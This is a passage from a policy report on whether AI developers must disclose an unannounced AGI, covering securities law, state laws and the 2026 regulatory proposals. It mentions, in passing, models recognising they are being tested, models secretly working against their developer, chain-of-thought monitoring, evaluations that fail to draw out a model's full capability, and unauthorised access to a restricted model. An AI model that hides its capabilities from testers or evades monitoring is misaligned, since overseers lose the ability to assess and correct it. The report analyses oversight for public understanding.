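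After day 0, the developer's lawyers would therefore look closely at anything it said in public:

- If it says nothing about its unreleased models, investors probably have no claim under this rule.
- If an analyst asks whether it has AGI and the chief executive declines to comment, the answer is the same.
- If the chief executive says that no model can yet do most people's jobs, that is false, and investors who sold their shares because of it may be able to sue.
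- If the company says that its research is "progressing steadily" while the new model is doing most of it, the statement may be a half-truth.

The law does require some disclosure. A listed company must file quarterly and annual reports that cover its main risks and known trends likely to affect its results. A newly listed company with a calendar financial year would have until 31 March, again day 58, to file its annual report. *Macquarie* limits investors' right to sue over something missing from such a report, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, can still act.

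Nasdaq's rules come closest to a general duty to disclose. Except in unusual circumstances, a company on the exchange must promptly publish information that would be expected to affect its share price, and Nasdaq's guidance gives new products and discoveries as examples. The guidance also lets a company wait if it can keep the matter confidential and an announcement would harm its legitimate business aims. A developer could make a good case that this exception covers a secret AGI, because an announcement would alert its rivals. If Nasdaq disagreed, it could halt trading or delist the company, but investors generally can't sue over a breach of the exchange's rules.

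The law is much stricter about using a secret than about keeping one. In November 1963 Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company, drilled into an exceptional ore deposit in Ontario. It kept quiet for five months while it acquired the surrounding land. A federal appeals court later accepted that the company had a valid business reason for its silence, but held that employees who had bought shares in the meantime had broken the law. Staff who knew about an unannounced AGI could likewise keep the secret lawfully, but they couldn't trade the company's shares until the news was public. The company also couldn't privately tell a favoured fund manager, because a listed company that gives material news to selected investors must generally give it to everyone.

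### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic has been subject to these rules since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. It announced that it had submitted a confidential draft filing to the SEC, at the start of June according to Tech Trenches, and the public version followed on 26 October. For almost five months, officials could read the filing but most investors could not, although Reuters obtained a draft in September.

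The public filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Several warnings in the draft and public versions bear on whether Anthropic would recognise AGI. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the draft warned that models can develop unexpected capabilities during training, and that the company might discover them only after release and a serious incident. The draft also called models' possible awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The public version adds that Anthropic cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warns that AI-assisted research could move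 "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

These passages are useful evidence, because a company has legal reasons to be accurate in a prospectus. They also protect Anthropic, because an investor who complained that it took a year to notice it had AGI would have to explain why the warning was not enough. The number of pages is therefore weak evidence of how worried the company is. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings at the University of Florida, who noted that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks.

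Warning investors that something may happen does not protect a company that knows it already has. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, over this. Alphabet had referred them to general warnings about security flaws when it allegedly knew that one had already exposed users' data. If Anthropic were the company in the example, it could not safely write in its annual report that its models "may in future" outperform people at most work. It would have to correct the statement or avoid the subject.

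Anthropic would find it hard to avoid the subject. In thezvi's reading, the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. Thezvi is a commentator with strong views on AI risk, but if he is right, progress towards closing the loop is among the most important facts about the company. An annual report that omitted a decisive advance would risk being a half-truth as a whole.

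A new share sale would make silence even riskier. Under a separate provision, investors can sue if a registration statement, the document a company files to sell shares, leaves out a material fact that the rules required. But Anthropic has little immediate need to sell more shares. Thezvi puts its cash and short-term investments at about $131 billion, against computing commitments of roughly $800 billion over many years. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders to require more openness, because a single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on normal matters.

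The Riemann proof raises a milder version of the same problem. Some of Anthropic's leaders apparently knew about it before trading began. A proof brings in almost no money, so its materiality would depend on how much it revealed about the company's next models. No public evidence shows that Anthropic broke a rule, but the episode shows how soon a listed developer can face this kind of decision.

### OpenAI and companies that claim too much

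OpenAI still appears to be privately held. If so, it files no quarterly or annual reports with the SEC, has no duties to Nasdaq, and can tell a few investors about a model in confidence without telling the public. In the example, a private developer could stay silent past day 58 without breaking any securities rule.

The ban on fraud still applies when a private company sells shares. In 2025, prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that overseas workers had completed the purchases by hand. In 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI.

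Those claims were easy to check, because either a computer or a person completed the purchase. "We have AGI" is closer to an opinion. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the speaker does not hold it, or leaves out important facts about its basis. An executive who sincerely called a model AGI would have a fair defence. That defence would be much weaker if the company was selling shares at the time and had not mentioned that the model failed most of the company's internal tests of real work. So the law discourages reckless claims of AGI more than vague ones.

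### Whether any duty depends on AGI

Nothing in any of these regimes depends on whether the model is AGI. If the model in the example had narrowly failed to meet the Charter's definition on day 0, the company would have sent the same summaries to the same state offices and the same notification, if any, to Brussels. Its lawyers would have given nearly the same advice about investors.

A start-up with no revenue would not have to tell anyone it had reached AGI if its training run was too small for any of the thresholds and it kept the model in-house, raised no money and had no accidents.

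Existing disclosure duties therefore depend on computing power, danger, incidents, release and investors. They would still sometimes apply to AGI, because a large developer's AGI would probably also be dangerous, extremely valuable and expensive to train. State officials would receive some information about it within about three months, and shareholders in a listed company might receive more. A private company could avoid telling anyone else as long as it did not release the model and had no accidents.

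The table sets out the position if nothing goes wrong. The dates assume that the company reports at the end of each calendar quarter.

| Regime | Who must be told, and what | When | Does the public see it? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Emergency services office: a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Day 58 | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Financial services department: who the company is, then a similar summary | Before use in New York, then day 58 | Not the summary | $1 million, then $3 million, as announced |
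| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency: a similar summary. Independent auditor: evidence of compliance | Summaries regularly; audits from 2028 (day 334 or later) | Possibly some audit results | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | European Commission: that training passed 10^25 calculations | Before day 0, or never if the Act exempts internal use | Perhaps the model's name | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
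| Federal order of June 2026 | Government: voluntary access before release | Never, without a release | No | None |
| Securities law, listed company | Investors: material risks and trends, and whatever keeps other statements from misleading | Annual report by day 58, or sooner if the company speaks or sells shares | Yes | Damages and SEC penalties, with no single cap |
| Securities law, private company | Buyers of its shares: whatever keeps its statements from misleading | When it sells shares | No | As above |
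| White House Accord | Board committee and outside auditor: whether controls work | No deadline | No | None |

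## What new disclosure rules are proposed

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed rules that would cover models no customer has used. Two days later, Patel suggested a change to Anthropic's version. Some of these proposals would require a company to show outsiders how capable its internal models are, which existing law mostly does not require, but none would require it to announce AGI.

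A company that prefers not to disclose is the hardest case for any of the proposed rules. In the earlier example, a San Francisco developer's internal model turns out on 1 February 2027 to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Suppose the company's leaders want nobody outside to know.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's outline for a federal law would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile opinion piece, both summarise its five principles:

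- **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it and before using it in-house, as well as before releasing it. It would tell the public about serious incidents, but could give the most sensitive material only to evaluators or regulators.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity and for loss of control. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
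- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit outside assessors with access like an employee's.
- **A waiting period.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the period, and safety work would probably be exempt.
- **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds, with safety requirements for each, and could block a model that passed a threshold without meeting them.

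Under current law, California would receive the silent developer's first summary on day 58. Amodei's rule would require a risk assessment sooner, before the researchers started using the model. But the assessment would still be about danger, and the company would write it. Thezvi doubts that anyone could design a report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate safety policy.

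Outside testing is harder to game, but the testers would be looking for particular dangers. A well-behaved AGI with good safeguards might pass without anyone asking how much ordinary work it could do.

The waiting period and the capability thresholds would change more, because both depend on how capable a model is. An agency could not apply them without measurements of unreleased models, so officials would learn about a large advance even if it had caused no harm. Someone would have to define "significantly more capable," though. Suppose it meant a gain of at least five points on Epoch's capability index. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and its predecessor Sol 162, so OpenAI could have used Astra to develop its successor immediately. A developer could also advance in steps of four points and never have to wait, unless the agency added the steps together.

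The power to block a model also gives a company a new reason to hide what the model can do. A developer that expects a high test score to stop its research may put little effort into drawing out the model's best performance, so testers would need enough time and access to do this themselves.

### What Anthropic does without a law

Anthropic has adopted weaker versions of several of these rules. It is trying out a 14-day wait after training, during which a model that advances the frontier can't work on the capabilities of future models. Staff can still use it for safety and security research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants in law, though he said Anthropic might lengthen it.

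If a company trained a new model every 180 days, with a 14-day wait it could use each model for capabilities research for 92% of the time before the next one arrived. A 90-day wait would reduce that to 50%.

Amodei has a commercial reason to want the longer wait to bind everyone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead could lose all of it by waiting 90 days alone, while a wait that applied to everyone would keep the companies in roughly the same order. A universal wait would also reward cheating, because a developer that secretly used its new model during the wait would get up to three months of faster research that its honest rivals had given up.

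Anthropic's other steps include:

- delaying the pretraining of its next model from November to January, or later if its safeguards aren't ready
- requiring its Responsible Scaling Officer to sign off a risk assessment before each more powerful training run
- moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow
- finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems
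- pausing the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better

The last of these may well prevent harm, but it also widens the internal–external gap for as long as it lasts.

### How far embedded evaluators can see

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. During a waiting period, for example, outsiders can't tell whether a model is idle or designing its successor.

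Anthropic gave METR this kind of access in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

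If the silent developer had evaluators like these, they would probably hear about the new model within days, because its researchers would be talking about it so much. Telling the public would be harder, because the evaluators would have to present the model's general ability as a finding about risk, and the company might insist that the test scores were commercially sensitive. The result would probably resemble that of METR's November review of Anthropic, which was separate from the embedded programme. People learned from that review that progress had roughly doubled, but they saw little of the evidence.

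Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. A law that required "embedded evaluators" without specifying their right to publish could leave developers in control of what the evaluators publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Thezvi welcomes the choice but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something,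 Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Apollo's assignment is also narrow. It will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether the company would notice. An AGI that did exactly what OpenAI wanted could pass this assessment.

Evaluators' independence is another concern, because the companies choose who reviews them. METR is funded by donations and, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, takes no money from the developers it evaluates or from their employees. But developers give it free access to their models, and some of its staff used to work for them. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators could come from the government or from private organisations it licenses. A licence would set a minimum standard, but a company could still pick the most agreeable licensed firm unless the government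 made the choice.

### Patel's amendment: release it or don't build with it

Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but would also require a model to be available to the public for at least 90 days before a company could use it to build a successor. He thinks wide use would help developers find and correct misbehaviour, show the public and governments what AI can do, and make it harder for one company to gather extraordinary power in private. He also expects it to make the race less intense.

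Companies could still keep some models to themselves and take time to build safeguards before a release. Patel would even let them make the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up during the wait.

This proposal would put the most pressure on a developer that wanted to keep its AGI secret. To use the AGI to work on a successor from 1 June 2027, the developer would have to release the AGI model by 3 March. It could stay silent only by breaking the rule or giving up the most valuable use of a secret AGI.

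Some people inside the companies think their best models are already too dangerous to release, because a determined user might get around a model's safeguards and get help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a model its developer can't control in public is even more dangerous inside the data centre where it is building the next one. He thinks the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor.

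That reply is strong if the danger is that the model itself will misbehave, but weaker if the danger comes from the people using it. A model might obey every instruction and have filters that stop 99.9% of harmful requests. If 1,000 members of the public each tried once to get help with a weapon, on average one would succeed. A few hundred vetted researchers might never try. The company could reasonably consider this model safe enough for research but too dangerous to sell.

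Restricting access doesn't remove the risk either. Freedom Bunker reports that a group on Discord, a chat service, gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the first day of its restricted release.

A legislator would also need to decide how closely the public model must resemble the internal one. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research only if Fable, a related but more restricted model, was already public. That rule seems sensible when the two models are nearly the same, but a developer with an AGI could release a version that refused most difficult work and claim to have complied. If that version also refused to do AI research, outsiders could not test the ability that made the rule necessary.

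### OpenAI's shared limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman propose two principles for the whole industry. The first would limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, though the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

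They think perplexity, used with other evaluations, is the most promising basis for those thresholds. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its models are doing. A week earlier, Pachocki had suggested a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as one possible milestone. Chain-of-thought monitors look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

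Such thresholds would not require anyone to agree on what AGI means. But perplexity doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, a weakness Pachocki himself lists, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The silent developer might therefore reach AGI through better training in reasoning without crossing the threshold, unless the "other evaluations" detected it.

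The bigger gap is in enforcement. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's plan leaves open what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it. The later statement does not settle these points, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) finds no role in it for government and no consequence for a company that breaks the rules. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

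OpenAI has at least published its perplexity figures, which it describes as a concrete step towards a shared measure. It said it had "decided to publish" its progress over time but set no schedule, although UA.News took this as a promise to publish regularly. If its next model is far better, OpenAI can keep the score private without breaking its word.

The table compares the proposals. Its last column gives the easiest way for the silent developer to keep its AGI secret under each one.

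| Proposal | Trigger | What the developer must show | Who sees it | Enforcement | Easiest way to stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Amodei) | Training, internal use or release of a new frontier model | Risks and serious incidents | Regulators and evaluators; the public for incidents | Federal law | Report the dangers and leave out general ability |
| Testing and auditing (Amodei) | A new frontier model | The model and its safeguards | Government or licensed testers | Power to block the model | Rely on the testers to look only for specific dangers |
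| Embedded evaluators (Amodei) | Being a frontier company | Most of what staff can see | Evaluators, then the public through their reports | Federal law | Redact the reports |
| Waiting period (Amodei) | A significantly more capable model | How capable the model is | An agency | Ban on using the model for capabilities research | Tell the agency and nobody else |
| Pacing (Amodei) | Passing a capability threshold | Adequate safeguards | An agency | Power to block the model | Tell the agency and nobody else |
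| Public release (Patel) | Using a model to build its successor | The model itself | Everyone | A legal ban on using the model this way | Release a much weaker version |
| Shared limits (OpenAI) | Passing an agreed threshold | Perplexity, other results and safeguards | Not specified | None specified | Refuse to take part |

### Telling the public or telling an official

Most of Amodei's rules would send information to a small group of people who must keep much of it confidential. Anthropic justifies this by arguing that some details would help criminals or rivals. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish, defending the redactions in METR's November report, added that helping others go faster would worsen the dangers METR was worried about.

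This is a good argument for keeping a method secret, but it is less convincing for a result. Rivals who learn that a model can do most office work still have to find out how to build it. They may try harder, though, and under some conditions a race becomes more dangerous when everyone knows who is ahead. OpenAI weighed the same risk and came to a different conclusion about its perplexity scores. Pachocki accepted that the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

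The case for telling the public is that the public should decide how capable AI becomes. OpenAI wrote that society must determine how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Voters can't do that, or judge how well officials respond, if only a company, its evaluators and a few officials know how capable the best models are. Kokotajlo predicted that a developer would inform the White House and not the public, which is what would happen if every confidential reporting duty worked as intended. A president who knew about an AGI before the public did might regulate it, ignore it or want to use it.

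Confidential notice has one practical advantage because it makes a company more likely to be candid. The company might show an evaluator failed tests and worrying transcripts that it would never publish. If a rule made everything public, companies might write shorter and more guarded documents.

Legislators could require a developer to publish a brief comparison of its best internal and public models, like the one Anthropic gave for its Fermat project, and to show the evidence behind it to evaluators who could confirm the comparison.

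### Who would watch the regulators

Critics often accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an established company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, made this charge in 2025. The charge gained force in October 2026 with the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to UA.News, one of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In his November essay, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could build on.

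A critic quoted by Hot Air objected that Anthropic's sample legislation defined a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 calculations, about 1% of the critic's figure for today's leading models. A threshold that low could burden companies far from the frontier, but it would also be more likely to cover a developer that had found a way to train AGI with much less computation. California's threshold of 10^26 might miss such a developer. One compromise would be to require only a short notice from smaller developers and impose the full set of duties on the largest.

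UA.News reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation because regulatory capture normally happens slowly and behind closed doors, while people are arguing about AI rules in public. His point is fair for the debate over the law, but it is less reassuring about what would happen after the law passed, because an agency and a few licensed evaluators would then work mostly in private with the companies they supervised.

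Freedom Bunker reports a related objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He complains that Amodei spends pages on how to make AI behave well but none on how to do the same for the officials who would have the power to shut it down. Amodei does include some checks. The agency would have to follow a defined procedure before it blocked a model, states could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. But courts and voters can correct an agency only if they can see its decisions. If it published each decision to block or approve a model, with its reasons, outsiders could at least notice if one company kept getting favourable treatment.

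Voluntary pauses are similarly hard for outsiders to verify. One critic on X suggested that Anthropic had missed its pretraining schedule and presented the delay as restraint. The company's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and attributed it to stronger protection against theft, which makes that explanation less likely. Still, Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, and outsiders can't tell how much progress it gave up. Nor can they verify OpenAI's claim that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". OpenAI complains that it must make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Evaluators at every company could help provide that information.

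American rules would not reach developers in China. Hot Air argues that no Chinese company would admit Western auditors, so slowing American companies would help their foreign rivals. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. A single 90-day wait could use up a quarter to half of that lead if Chinese developers did not wait too. This is a serious objection to the waiting period but a much weaker one to disclosure, because a company can let evaluators examine a model without stopping work.

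### A bill to ban superintelligence

Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar argues that people must ban AI that is too powerful for them to control, and that laws are better than blog posts.

A ban on superintelligence would not necessarily cover AGI, and lawyers for a developer that had kept quiet would raise that distinction first. If the ban did apply, a developer that admitted what its model could do would have to give the model up and might be punished, so it would have a much stronger reason to keep quiet. The ban would therefore depend even more than Amodei's plan on inspectors who could find unreported models. It would also depend on employees willing to talk, and the federal bill to protect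 them is still waiting for a vote.
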